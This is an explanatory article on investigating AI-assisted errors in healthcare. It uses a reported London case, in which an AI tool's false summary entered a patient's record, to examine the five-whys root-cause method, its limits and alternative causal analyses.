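# Root-cause analysis of AI-assisted decision failures in healthcare: the five-whys method and its limits

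## What an AI-assisted decision failure is

Hospitals and general practices use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes, summarise incoming letters, suggest diagnostic codes and warn staff about patients who may be deteriorating. With most of these tools, a clinician or clerk has to check the output before it enters the record or anyone acts on it. Sometimes a wrong output passes that check, and the organisation has to work out why. Since the 1990s, healthcare has mostly investigated incidents through root cause analysis (RCA), a family of structured methods for finding their underlying causes. One of the simplest RCA techniques is the five whys, in which the investigator asks "why?" about five times in sequence and treats the last answer as the root cause. When somebody has approved the AI's output, the questioning can easily stop at that person.

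### The London case

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), a *Fortune* article, describes a healthy Londoner in his mid-twenties who received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a standard yearly check for people with diabetes in the UK. He did not have diabetes and had never shown any sign of it. He worried briefly that a doctor had diagnosed him without his knowing, then assumed the letter was an administrative mistake.

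The next day he had a routine blood test, booked before the letter came. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and he confirmed that he was not diabetic. They looked through his notes together and found AI-generated summaries. He then asked for his full records. The entry that had introduced the diabetes diagnosis was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from Anima Health, which sells document-handling and triage software to general practices.

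The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but did not mention it. It described a man with chest pain and shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed a type 2 diabetes diagnosis from late 2024 and several current medications, with doses and instructions. According to the patient and several other medical records that Nolan saw, none of this was accurate. The letter behind the summary had supposedly come from a "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

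The official explanation came from Dr Matthew Noble, a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), rather than from the practice. He told Nolan that the practice makes limited use of supervised AI and that the error was a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, who condenses incoming letters for the patient's record, had spotted the mistake and was correcting it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble added that Anima's software only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human must review every document before staff act on it or file it. Another NHS employee, whom Nolan does not name, instead emphasised the AI's role, calling such human errors "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

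Anima (2024) had described the document tool much as Noble did. The software reads an incoming letter, matches it to a patient and writes a short summary. It then suggests follow-up tasks and clinical codes, the standard labels that classify diagnoses and procedures in a record, and leaves them "for your team to approve". The company estimates that handling a letter by hand can take ten minutes or more, and that the tool cuts this by more than half. A later customer story, Anima (2025), describes the approval step. Each suggested code comes with a quotation from the letter, and the coder deletes codes that do not belong and adds any that are missing. Over one week, this customer's coders removed an average of 0.6 codes per document and added 1.2. Anima offers these figures as a sign of reliability, but they count only the changes coders made and so exclude any wrong codes that nobody noticed.

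Much of the London case remains unexplained. Nolan writes that the screening invitation presumably came from the false summary, but nobody has confirmed the link. Nobody has said publicly which document Annie was working from, or how tonsillitis became angina in the summary. The address reads like placeholder text from a template or test file, though that is a guess. The summariser's training and workload are also unknown, as are what distracted them and how the screen showed the two versions. Noble described the error as a one-off, but that is hard to test because no one has published a check of the practice's other AI summaries.

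Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. The company, the practice and the NHS do not appear to have published an investigation or a fuller reply since. In early November 2026, no title in Anima's list of posts referred to the incident. According to Pulse Today, a publication for general practitioners (GPs), clinicians can report software problems, including false positive results, through the Yellow Card scheme run by the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It is not known whether anyone filed such a report about this incident.

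The silence does not prove that anyone broke a rule. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, the national policy on responding to incidents, is mandatory for providers under the NHS Standard Contract but optional for other primary care providers.

### The basic terms

NHS England defines a patient safety incident as an unintended or unexpected event in care, including an omission, that harmed one or more patients or could have harmed them. The London case fits this definition even though the man was not physically harmed. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* counts near misses as incidents. In one of its examples, which is close to the man's experience, a service invites a patient for the wrong procedure and the patient queries it before attending. Staff should record such an event and grade it as causing no physical and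 no psychological harm. The man's evening of worry would rate as low psychological harm at most.

Under the same guidance, staff should grade only the harm that occurred and not speculate about worse harm that might have followed. A record that falsely lists heart disease, diabetes and several drugs gets the lowest grade if somebody notices the error in time. The grade is therefore a poor guide to how much an organisation could learn from the event.

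A reviewer is the clinician or staff member who must check an AI output before anyone acts on it or files it. It is not settled whether the reviewer must be a clinician. Anima had registered Annie with the MHRA as a low-risk Class I medical device, and Nolan reports that tools in this class need a clinician's review. Noble spoke of "a human reviewer", and the person who did the review was a summariser, who may or may not have clinical training. Other practices have similar arrangements. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), a notice to patients, says that "trained practice staff" review and validate every code the AI suggests from their letters.

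An approved AI error is a wrong AI output that a reviewer was required to check and that entered care with that person's approval. Approval means signing, saving or filing the output, whatever the reviewer believed at the time. According to Noble, the London summariser knew the summary was wrong, but the false version still entered the record through that person's save, so the case counts. An approved AI error can also result from automation bias, in which a reviewer over-trusts the software and barely reads its output. An investigator who learns only that a human approved the output cannot tell which of these happened.

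Such errors can arise in consultations as well as in letters. AI scribes are software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Healthwatch England, a body that speaks for patients, found that scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. If a clinician was supposed to check such a note but signed it unchanged, the mistake was also an approved AI error.

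A contributory factor is any condition or action that made the incident more likely, whether or not the incident would have happened without it. The distraction that Noble mentioned is an example. A systemic cause is a problem in design, workload, procurement, policy or regulation that would affect anyone doing the job. In a hypothetical case where a program made it easy to save a draft in place of its correction, replacing the person who made that mistake would do little to prevent the next one.

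Safety researchers make a related distinction between active failures close to the accident, such as an unsafe act by front-line staff, and latent conditions deeper in the organisation, such as poor equipment design or a shortage of staff. Wong and Pawlicki (2025) explain in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that latent conditions deserve particular attention because one flaw in a training programme can cause several different mistakes on the front line, so correcting the flaw can prevent more than correcting any one of the mistakes.

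### Events that resemble an approved AI error

Some failures look much the same to the patient but raise different questions for the investigator. The simplest is an AI acting without any review. In its 2024 description, Anima announced a coming feature that would let practices automate whole sequences of steps, such as checking blood results for abnormal lipid levels and then texting and emailing the patient to book an appointment. If the software misread a result and sent the message straight out, nobody would have approved it, so the investigator would need to ask who decided that this step needed no check, and why.

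A reviewer can also overrule an output that was right. A coder might delete a correctly suggested code for a drug allergy because the letter mentions the allergy only in passing. The coder's deletion then makes the record wrong, and the original suggestion is evidence of what the record should have contained. Some of the 0.6 codes per document that coders removed in Anima's customer story may have been correct, since a count of deletions does not show which were justified.

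Harm can follow even when the output is correct and the reviewer rightly approves it. For example, a tool could correctly suggest an urgent referral and a clerk could approve it, only for the task list to send it to a doctor who left the practice a month earlier. The failure is in the workflow, the steps that carry an approved output to the person who has to act on it, so retraining the clerk or improving the AI's accuracy would not help the next patient.

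Sometimes a clinician stops the error. *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database concerns a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. By a nurse's account, an apparently AI-generated alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompted a plan to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids, which may have been inappropriate for that patient. A clinician intervened. By the NHS definition this would still be a patient safety incident, because the patient could have been harmed, but it is not an AI error that a clinician approved. Investigators could usefully ask what allowed the clinician to catch the problem.

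Investigators have to reconstruct the events before they can classify them, which may take some work. For example, if the London screening invitation turned out to have come from an unrelated mix-up, the false entry would still be an AI error that someone approved, but it would no longer explain the invitation.

### What an investigation does

From the late 1990s, the patient safety movement looked to aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries for ways to learn from accidents, and health systems around the world endorsed root cause analysis (RCA) for investigating serious incidents. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) stress that RCA is a range of tools, not a single technique. They argue that healthcare applied it widely without enough attention to what made it work in the industries it came from. For instance, other high-risk industries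 use expert accident investigators, whereas in healthcare a local team usually carries out the RCA.

Early root-cause analyses had no standard form. Wong and Pawlicki describe simple analyses in the 1990s that consisted of brainstorming and the five whys, and more elaborate ones that established a timeline and then looked for active failures and latent conditions. The elaborate version now follows a fairly regular sequence. A team from several professions collects hospital records, staff statements and rotas. It sets out the order of events, notes what the documents do not explain, and interviews the people involved. It then works out the causes from this material and writes recommendations with an action plan. When Peerally and colleagues wrote, the deadline for all of this was 60 days in the UK and 45 in the United States.

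Wong and Pawlicki work through the stages using a radiotherapy incident, to which they add some plausible details. Staff treated a patient with rectal cancer 10 centimetres away from the intended position. The timeline began at the planning session, where the patient refused the small tattoo that normally guides positioning, so staff used a temporary marker. They measured the beam position from the tip of the tailbone, but the treatment chart listed the marker as the reference point, and the two were 10 centimetres apart. An urgent check before treatment did not reveal the mistake.

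That sequence showed where the checks had failed, and the interviews revealed why. A change in the patient's condition had brought the treatment forward, and a planner who had not attended the planning session had taken over under time pressure. Just before the treatment day, confusion about whether the session would go ahead had left a final overview unfinished. The analysis also found problems with the department's process for defining acceptable positioning methods and how staff should document them. A team that had stopped at the timeline would have reported only a wrong chart entry and a check that missed it.

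Published procedures are meant to keep investigators from stopping there. The London Protocol, a British method from 2004, lists contributory factors to consider. *From Blame to Learning* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2025) gives the eight levels in the protocol's 2024 edition as patient, individual, task, team, work environment, information and technology systems, organisation and culture, and institutional context. It also says that, when the protocol is applied to a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool, the investigation should cover the algorithm, the tool's place in the clinical pathway, staff training and the steps taken to make sure that staff assessed the tool's results critically. Recommendations should be specific enough to carry out and budget for, so "more training" on its own is not enough.

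The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which last updated its RCA process in 2021, relies on rules about what may count as a cause. The team must look for the preceding cause of every human error, and it cannot treat a breach of procedure as the root cause. Under those rules, a team given an explanation such as Noble's would still have to find out what caused the distraction and the mistaken save.

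## How the five-whys method works

An investigator could use the five whys to find out what led to the mistaken save in London. The method comes from Toyota, where Taiichi Ohno, one of the creators of the company's production system, told staff to ask "why?" five times about every matter. *The Five Whys Technique* (Serrat, 2009) credits it to an earlier figure, Sakichi Toyoda of Toyota Industries.

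### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. State the problem in plain words that the whole team accepts.
2. Ask why it happened and write down the answer.
3. Make that answer the subject of the next "why?", and keep going.
4. Stop at a cause that somebody can act on.
5. Fix that cause.

The first step can decide whether the rest is worth doing. In Lean Blog's *Rethinking the Five Whys in Lean Problem Solving* (2015), the consultant Mark Graban describes a hospital team that wanted staff to scan 100% of the paper records patients brought to outpatient surgery into the electronic record. Staff were scanning only 35%. When somebody asked the surgical department, its staff pointed out that the papers were printouts from the same electronic record, and the team changed its goal to zero. If it had begun by asking why staff weren't scanning, it could have spent a long time on a problem that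 hardly mattered.

People also go wrong at the third step by asking several related questions, none of which takes up the answer to the one before. Graban's *The 5 Whys Only Work When They’re Sequential, Not Scattershot* gives a lightly disguised example from his coaching. The person asked why patients waited so long for discharge, why consulting physicians were slow to respond and why no transporters were available. Graban contrasts this with a proper chain from a hospital pharmacy. Medicines reached patients late because the unit had to wait for deliveries. The deliveries were slow because preparing the first intravenous doses took too long, and preparation took too long because staff lost time in the work area. They lost time because they had to walk too much, and they walked too much because the layout was inefficient.

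It is less obvious where to stop. One of Graban's readers asked how anyone could know that the layout was the root cause and not another symptom. Graban replied that further questions would soon lead to the architects and then to a lack of engineering education in healthcare, which would take years or decades to change. The pharmacy, by contrast, could move some of its furniture that month. The Minnesota Department of Health's *5 Whys Tool*, a worksheet for hospitals, likewise defines root causes as the most fundamental contributing factors "that can be addressed". The "root" therefore depends partly on who is asking and what they can change.

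### Ohno's stopped machine

The standard example comes from Ohno's book on the Toyota Production System and concerns a machine that stopped working. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys*, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. Why did the machine stop? An overload blew the fuse.
2. Why was there an overload? The bearing had too little lubrication.
3. Why did it have too little? The lubrication pump was not pumping enough.
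4. Why not? The pump's shaft was worn and rattling.
5. Why was the shaft worn? The pump had no strainer, so metal scraps got in.

A manager who replaced only the fuse would soon have to replace it again, and a new pump would wear out like the old one. A strainer protects the shaft, which in turn protects the pump, the bearing and the fuse.

The method works well here because the machine is a closed mechanism with few parts, and each part affects the next in a known way. An engineer can open the pump to look at the shaft, and can test the causes one at a time. If lubricating the bearing by hand stops the overload, the second answer was right. The Lean Enterprise Institute recommends checking the logic by reading the chain from the bottom up with "therefore" between the steps. There was no strainer, therefore metal damaged the shaft, therefore the pump drew too little lubricant, and so on up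 to the stopped machine. If one "therefore" sounds wrong, the chain has a gap.

In Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), Graban points out that the first and last answers in Ohno’s example each contain two causes, so the full chain has seven whys. Art Smalley, who used to work at Toyota, has said that five was simply the number of whys this case took.

Graban is more concerned that the chain stops too early, because nobody asks why the strainer was missing. He extends a version of the story from Toyota's website, in which the machine is a robot and the strainer a filter. A team member had taken the filter to repair another robot because the stockroom had none left, and the stockroom had none because the company reordered filters too late. The remedy is now to change the rule for ordering spare parts. An investigator who stopped after asking why the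 filter was missing would have learned only that a team member took it, and might have told them not to do it again.

### How the method reached healthcare

The five whys spread through healthcare along with RCA. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, in 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring RCA after sentinel events. These are serious incidents that harm patients or put them at risk of serious harm. Relias Media's *Root-cause analysis vital to sentinel event policy* reports that the Commission's early definition of RCA included repeatedly asking why and concentrating on systems and processes rather than individual performance.

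By 2016 the technique was among the most widely taught approaches to RCA in healthcare. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) names the World Health Organization (WHO), the NHS in England, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement and the Joint Commission among its promoters. For WHO, it cites the organization's 2011 curriculum guide, which universities use to teach patient safety to students of medicine, nursing, midwifery, dentistry and pharmacy. The Joint Commission's publishing arm, Joint Commission Resources, lists a five-whys template as new material in the draft table of contents of an RCA handbook.

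The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, teaches a version with some safeguards. In its *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit*, staff from several professions define the problem as a pattern, not just an isolated event. They then ask "why?" at least five times and change the system so that the problem does not recur. On its web page for the tool, the institute adds that a problem may have several root causes and that people who see different parts of the system may answer differently. It refers anyone who wants a more comprehensive RCA procedure to RCA2.

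Card thinks the five-whys technique probably became popular because of Toyota's reputation and because it is simple and easy to teach. He says its spread did not depend on evidence that it works.

### The monument story

Teachers of the five whys often use a story about the Washington Monument. The stone is deteriorating because staff clean it with harsh chemicals. They need the chemicals to remove pigeon droppings. The pigeons come to eat spiders, the spiders come to eat midges, and the midges come because the monument's lights are the first to go on at night. The solution is to switch the lights on an hour later. The story is a good lesson because few people would think to check the lighting first when marble is crumbling.

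Gross (2014), in *5 Whys Folklore*, checked the story after years of questions from sceptical students. He traced it to Donald Messersmith, an insect specialist at the University of Maryland, and corresponded with him. The real study concerned the Lincoln and Jefferson Memorials, not the Washington Monument. The main threat from cleaning was the large volume of water, not the chemicals, and cleaning was only one cause of the damage, along with acid rain, seepage and air pollution. The birds were starlings and sparrows, but the midges made most of the mess by splattering against the walls. In April 1990 a National Park Service manager told the Deseret News that staff had to sweep up a pile of midges every morning, and indicated with his hands that it was about a foot high.

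For six weeks in 1990 the Park Service tried turning the lights on an hour after sunset on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, while Messersmith and his students compared midge counts with those from other nights. Midge numbers fell by about 85%. But photographers wanted pictures of the lit memorials against the sunset, and tourists who had driven hundreds of miles for such a picture complained every day, so the Park Service returned to the old schedule. By September 1995 it was no longer considering the change. In the intervening years it had put up wires, spikes and netting, which did little to reduce the cleaning.

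The chain of questions led to a real cause and a remedy that worked on the midges. But it didn't prompt anyone to ask who else used the lights, so the objection came as a surprise. Card would keep using the story in the classroom because it teaches students first that a distant cause can matter, and then that an analysis must be broad enough to include the people a remedy will affect.

### The London case, one question at a time

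The same procedure can be applied to the London patient's screening letter, starting from the problem statement that a man without diabetes was invited to a diabetic eye screening. The table gives the most natural chain of answers and the basis for each.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Why did he receive the invitation? | His record listed type 2 diabetes. | Nolan saw the entry. The link to the invitation is only presumed. |
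| Why did his record list diabetes? | It contained a false summary labelled as the work of Annie, the AI tool. | Reported, from the records themselves |
| Why did the false summary enter the record? | The summariser saved the original version instead of the corrected one. | Reported, on Noble's word |
| Why did they save the wrong version? | The summariser was distracted. | Reported, on Noble's word |
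| Why were they distracted? | Unknown | Any answer would be a guess. |

The public facts provide only four answers. An investigator inside the practice could probably learn more about the distraction, but might see no need to. "The summariser was distracted" sounds like a root cause, and it meets the usual test for stopping because the practice can act on it straight away. The practice could remind staff to check which version they are saving, or retrain the summariser, but it has no such control over Anima's software.

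The chain also passes the "therefore" test fairly well, apart from the presumed link at the top. The summariser was distracted; therefore they saved the wrong version; therefore the record listed a disease the man did not have. The first of these links is weaker than any in Ohno's machine example. A pump without a strainer will keep letting metal in, whereas people in busy offices are often distracted and usually still save the right file. Nobody can repeat that moment without the distraction to see whether the summariser would have saved the correction.

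Prompts written to push investigators further do not necessarily help. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends the five whys as one part of a longer investigation. Its *System-Focused Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* tells interviewers never to accept "human error" as a final answer and to go on to ask, for example, whether there was a distraction, whether the person was tired and whether they had the right training. In the London case, asking about distraction leads straight to the answer Noble has already given, and asking about training points towards retraining. AHRQ regards retraining as a poor response to most incidents, partly because it draws attention away from other factors.

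### What defenders of the method say

Graban would probably call the London chain a misuse of the five whys. In his 2015 article, he lists a team stopping at "the nurse didn't follow the procedure" among the most common ways the technique goes wrong. His later article on Ohno's machine suggests a better next question, which came from an AI coaching tool he uses: why was it *possible* for the machine to run without a strainer? The corresponding question in London is why it was possible to save the uncorrected summary once somebody had begun to correct it. To answer that, an investigator would have to look at the software and the practice's procedures, and much less at the summariser's concentration.

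A chain of whys can pass through somebody's mistake and still end at a more useful cause. Serrat retells an example from an Amazon warehouse in 2004, where a worker had injured his thumb in a conveyor. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, went to a whiteboard and asked why. The thumb got caught because the worker was chasing his bag, which was on the moving conveyor. He had put the bag there before the conveyor started unexpectedly, and he had put it there because he was using the conveyor as a table. The conclusion was that the workstation needed a table. Bezos could easily have stopped one question earlier and told staff to keep their bags off the conveyor.

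Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, thought that most people answered the questions wrongly. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) preserves his remarks from a Toyota web page that has since disappeared. Minoura said that the only correct way to answer a "why?" is to go and observe. People without practical training deduce the answer instead. They quickly list five causes, deduce more causes for each, and end up unable to tell which are important. By Minoura's standard, the London table is not a proper five whys, because its answers come from a news report. Someone would have to sit with the summarisers as they work through real letters and see how often they are interrupted and how the screen distinguishes a draft from a correction.

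Graban also defends the five whys by arguing that it was never meant to be used alone. He places it within the fourth of eight steps, the analysis. Before that, a team clarifies the problem, breaks it down and sets a target. Afterwards, it develops remedies, carries them out, monitors the results and makes the successful remedies standard. In London, monitoring might show that retrained summarisers still sometimes saved the wrong version, and the team would then return to its analysis.

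Few people insist on exactly five questions. Serrat calls the five layers "arbitrary" and tells teams to continue until another "why?" yields nothing useful. He also expects each question to produce several answers. A team should write down the three or four sensible answers to the first "why?", follow up every plausible one, and check each on the spot before moving on. It ends up with about a dozen candidates and picks the most likely systemic cause. This is much more work than the single chain that most examples show, though it still ends with one cause.

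These defences reasonably describe how Toyota and its imitators use the technique at its best. But the technique they describe also requires direct observation, several lines of questioning and a larger process that tests the remedy. Hospitals have often adopted the questions without these other practices. Card notes that healthcare teams using the five whys for RCA do not usually work within a full system of lean management, the general approach that grew out of Toyota's methods.

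### The NHS's change of advice

The NHS used to recommend the technique with few reservations. NHS Improvement's *Root cause analysis* (2018) told staff that repeated questioning would reveal a problem's root cause, and that they could use the five whys alongside a full root-cause analysis or "in isolation". It said the technique's speed would help them direct resources to the true cause rather than symptoms.

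*Using five whys to review a simple problem*, a later version from NHS England and NHS Improvement, is much more cautious and describes the result as a "very superficial review of a simple problem". In its example, a patient arrived late in the operating theatre after a long wait for a trolley. Staff had to find a replacement because the safety rail on the first trolley had worn out and broken, and nobody had been checking it. One underlying reason may be that there was no maintenance schedule. The problem is similar to Ohno's in that a part wears out, somebody can inspect it, and a routine check would probably prevent a repeat.

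The two bodies now advise against using the five whys as a key technique for identifying causal factors in systems-based investigations of patient safety incidents that arise from a complex system. Staff must therefore decide which problems are simple. Paradies, whose company sells a rival method of root cause analysis, asked in 2007 how anyone could know whether a problem was simple before solving it. Staff could easily take a mistaken screening letter for a simple problem.

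## Why a single chain of whys misses systemic causes

A single chain of whys leaves out much of an incident, which is partly why a mistaken screening letter looks like a simple problem. Every step in the chain that ends with a distracted summariser may be true, but the chain doesn't explain how the AI produced a false diagnosis or why the software let someone save it. Card argues that more careful questioning would not fix this and that healthcare should stop using the five whys for RCA. He objects to three of the method's premises: that investigators should follow one causal path, that they should name one root cause at the end of it, and that this most distant cause is the best place to act.

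### One medication error, three chains

Card's example is a hospital patient who received medicine meant for someone else. He writes out three equally valid chains of whys that a competent team might produce.

| Why? | Printer chain | Purchasing chain | Staffing chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody checked the wristband. | The patient had no wristband. | Patients with similar names shared a room. |
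| 2 | The patient had no wristband. | The unit's wristband printer was broken. | Staff could not feasibly swap beds around. |
| 3 | The unit's printer was broken. | The organisation had bought an unreliable printer. | There were too few nurses for an influx of patients. |
| 4 | A label had jammed. | It had a poor process for choosing "non-clinical" equipment. | A norovirus outbreak had affected the nurses. |
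| 5 | The printer had a poor design. | Nobody saw such equipment as critical to safety. | Staff did not keep up time-consuming infection control. |
| 6 | | | The culture was to "just get the job done". |

The printer chain suggests buying a better printer, the purchasing chain suggests changing how the organisation buys equipment, and the staffing chain leads to the culture of the workplace. (The staffing chain has six answers, though Card presents it as a five-whys analysis.)

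The printer and purchasing chains follow almost the same reasoning. They end in different places because the purchasing team skipped two questions, why nobody checked the wristband and what exactly was wrong with the printer, which left two more whys for the organisation's own decisions. However, staff fail to check wristbands for many reasons unrelated to printers. They may not want to wake the patient, the band may be smudged, or they may have stopped trusting wristbands because the details are so often wrong. A team that never asks why nobody checked will not learn which of these applied.

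Card then compares the chains with a causal tree, a diagram that branches back from the incident to all its known causes and contributory factors. The tree for this one error has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes. They include the induction of agency staff, IT staffing and the lack of a forcing function, a design feature that stops people from continuing until they complete a step. A five-whys team would target one of these causes, or possibly two, which is less than 3% of the total.

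That figure illustrates the problem but does not measure how real teams perform. The number of causes in a tree depends on how finely the analyst divides them, and nobody would want to act on all 75. But even if merging causes halved that number, two targets would still be about 5% of the tree.

### How quickly the branches multiply

Arithmetic shows that Card's tree is not unusual. Suppose every event has two causes and an investigator traces them back through five levels. The levels contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 causes, or 62 in total. There are 32 possible chains, one for each cause at the fifth level, and each chain covers 5 of the 62 causes (8%). A team that treats only the last answer as the root cause acts on 1 of the 62 (under 2%).

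The share of causes that one chain covers falls quickly as the number of causes behind each event grows. With three causes behind each event, asking why five times produces 243 possible chains and 363 causes, and one chain covers five of those causes, or 1.4%.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much two teams would agree. If both chose at random in the two-cause tree, they would follow the same chain one time in 32. Half the time they would give different answers to the first question, and on average they would share about one answer out of five.

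In practice, teams do not choose branches at random, and a single cause, such as a shortage of staff, can lie behind several branches. Teams that start on different branches may therefore still reach the same cause, which is a point in the method's favour. But teams can also agree because they have the same habits. If ten practices each traced a wrong AI summary to an inattentive summariser, they might agree only because all ten began with the person who pressed "save".

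### Why joint causes have no unique root

Missing most of the tree matters because the missed causes are usually not just background to one real cause. Epidemiologists, who have to explain diseases with many causes, have a model that shows why. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as something that came before it and without which, other conditions being fixed, the case would not have happened when it did. Several such causes normally have to act together, and the paper calls a complete set of them, with nothing superfluous, a sufficient cause.

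*Assessing causality in epidemiology* credits the philosopher J. L. Mackie with the idea that a cause can be a factor that is not enough by itself to produce a result but is a necessary part of a combination that is enough. Other combinations might have produced the same result.

Suppose the false entry in London needed three things: an AI draft with an invented diagnosis, software that allowed someone to save this draft after starting to correct it, and a slip by the summariser. Without the invented diagnosis, there would have been nothing false to save. If the software had blocked the save, the slip would have had no effect, and if the summariser hadn't slipped, the corrected version would have gone into the record. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the entry, so the causal facts don't make any one of them the root. An investigator can still have good reasons to act on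 one first, such as cost or the number of other incidents it would prevent, but these are reasons for choosing a remedy, not for calling that factor the root cause.

Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% is also a mistake. In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, people who both smoke and drink have 12 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they did not smoke and 4 if they did not drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases occur only when people both smoke and drink.

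When a person has to approve AI output, every error that gets through can have both a human cause and an AI cause. Suppose a tool summarizes a million letters and puts a false diagnosis in 1,000 of the summaries, and reviewers miss 50 of those. Each of the 50 errors required both a false summary and a failed review, so human error caused 100% of them and the AI also caused 100%. If a model update then doubled the number of false summaries and reviewers caught the same proportion as before, 100 would get through, and the number of errors attributed to humans would double even though reviewers were just as careful.

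People tend to single out whatever happened last. Rothman and Greenland's example is a light switch, which seems to be the only cause of the light because it is usually the last part of the mechanism to act. The wiring, power supply and bulb are just as necessary, but people forget about them until the bulb burns out. Similarly, the reviewer of an AI summary can seem to be the only cause of a failure because the reviewer is usually the last to act, even though other causes were also necessary.

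### Two more chains for the London case

An investigator could pursue a chain of whys for A and B as persistently as for C in the previous section. Less is publicly known about both, so most of the answers below are conjecture.

The chain through the AI output starts with why the false summary listed diabetes, which nobody has explained. The address looks like a placeholder, so Annie may have processed a template or test document. In that case, the summary might have accurately described the wrong document, and the next question would be how that document came to be attached to this patient.

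Alternatively, the model may have made the content up. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* lists fabricated content as one form of AI hallucination. A manufacturer can therefore anticipate it, so the next question would be why no automatic check compared the summary with the letter. Perhaps the designers relied on the human reviewer to catch such errors. They may have thought this was enough because Annie was registered as a low-risk Class I device.

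That last guess has some support. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that many suppliers were probably "scrambling" to start Class 2a registration because they ought to have it. Class 2a brings stricter controls and can apply when people rely on a tool's output to make decisions about care. Anima was among the companies seeking it. This doesn't show that a different class would have prevented the false summary.

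If the London version of the software attached a quotation from the letter to each suggested code, as in Anima's customer story, the quotation for diabetes might show which of the two explanations is right. A genuine quotation would point to a wrong document, while an invented or missing one would point to a model error.

The chain through the software starts from the save:

1. Why did the false summary enter the record? The summariser saved the original version instead of the corrected one (reported, on Noble's word).
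2. Why was it possible to save the original after starting to correct it? Perhaps both versions remained available and the same command could save either (conjecture).
3. Why did no warning appear? Perhaps the software did not register that a correction was under way (conjecture).
4. Why not? Perhaps the designers had tested it only with reviewers who worked without interruption (conjecture).
5. Why did the practice accept this design? Perhaps nobody there tried interrupting a review before adopting the tool (conjecture).

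The three chains suggest quite different remedies.

| Chain | Possible remedy | Who could carry it out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reminders, retraining, or quiet time for reviewing | The practice | Another busy summariser makes the same slip. |
| AI output | Hold back any summary whose diagnoses do not appear in the letter, and search for other records with the same fault | Anima | The check misses a subtler error, and so does the reviewer. |
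| Software | Keep the correction by default, or show both versions and ask which to save | Anima, perhaps at its customers' request | A reviewer who notices nothing approves a false summary. |

According to Noble, the summariser had already spotted the mistake, so a course on spotting AI mistakes would not have addressed the failure. Changing the save step would have helped regardless of what distracted them, but it would not protect a patient whose reviewer had noticed nothing. Checking summaries against letters would protect patients in both cases, unless Annie had accurately summarised the wrong document. The false diagnosis would then match its source, and the software would need to check the patient's identity or the hospital's address instead.

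The practice would have to confirm the conjectures before asking Anima for any of these changes. But it would at least know what to ask, which it would not learn from the reviewer chain.

### The most distant cause is not always the best target

Critics sometimes complain that the five whys stops too early, but it can also go too far back. A cause close to the event can be the best place to act. If a hospital could install one perfect safeguard anywhere on the tree for the medication error, Card would make it impossible to give a medicine without checking the wristband. Whether the printer jammed, who had bought it and how many nurses had norovirus would then not matter for this kind of error. Perfect safeguards are rare, but Card thinks a well-designed bar-code reader with a forcing function would do more than a better printer to prevent another serious mix-up.

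He still considers distant causes important. The tree shows a task-driven and sometimes hostile culture, and changing it would improve almost every aspect of safety in the organisation, a far greater benefit than preventing one kind of mix-up. Some other causes are worth addressing because the remedy is cheap. For instance, staff could explain to patients why people keep asking them their name. This would be far from foolproof, but a hospital could do it quickly while it worked on something better.

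In London, the design of the save step is as close to the false entry as the summariser's slip, and a software change could address that design. Investigators can easily confuse the nearest cause with the nearest person, but one who wants to act near the event can choose to change the design.

### Where the questions stop

Every investigation needs a stop rule, a condition for when to stop asking why. Teams rarely write one down, and they tend to stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar explanation, or find something they can fix. For the London practice, "the summariser was distracted" meets all three conditions. Staff may have no way of finding out what happened inside Annie, distraction is a familiar explanation, and a manager can speak to the summariser that afternoon.

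Stopping at a cause you can fix is sensible advice in a setting like the hospital pharmacy in Graban's example, where staff could see and change the whole layout of their work area. A practice that uses a supplier's AI can see and change very little apart from what its own staff do. It does not have the model's test results, and it may not know whether other customers have reported the same fault. Following the advice therefore leads the practice to identify its staff's actions as the cause, even when nobody wants to blame them.

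Anima's engineers would probably stop asking why at a different point, because they could examine the model and the logs but could not see how often people interrupt a summariser in a London practice. They might well decide that the software had worked as designed and that the user had saved the wrong version. Both organisations could then settle on the summariser as the cause, each because it could not see the other's part of the system.

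Even before AI, it was not uncommon for healthcare teams to stop an investigation at a human error without finding out what led to it, according to reviews of several years of root-cause analyses cited by Wong and Pawlicki. They also describe "root cause seduction", the pull towards a single cause or a short list of causes.

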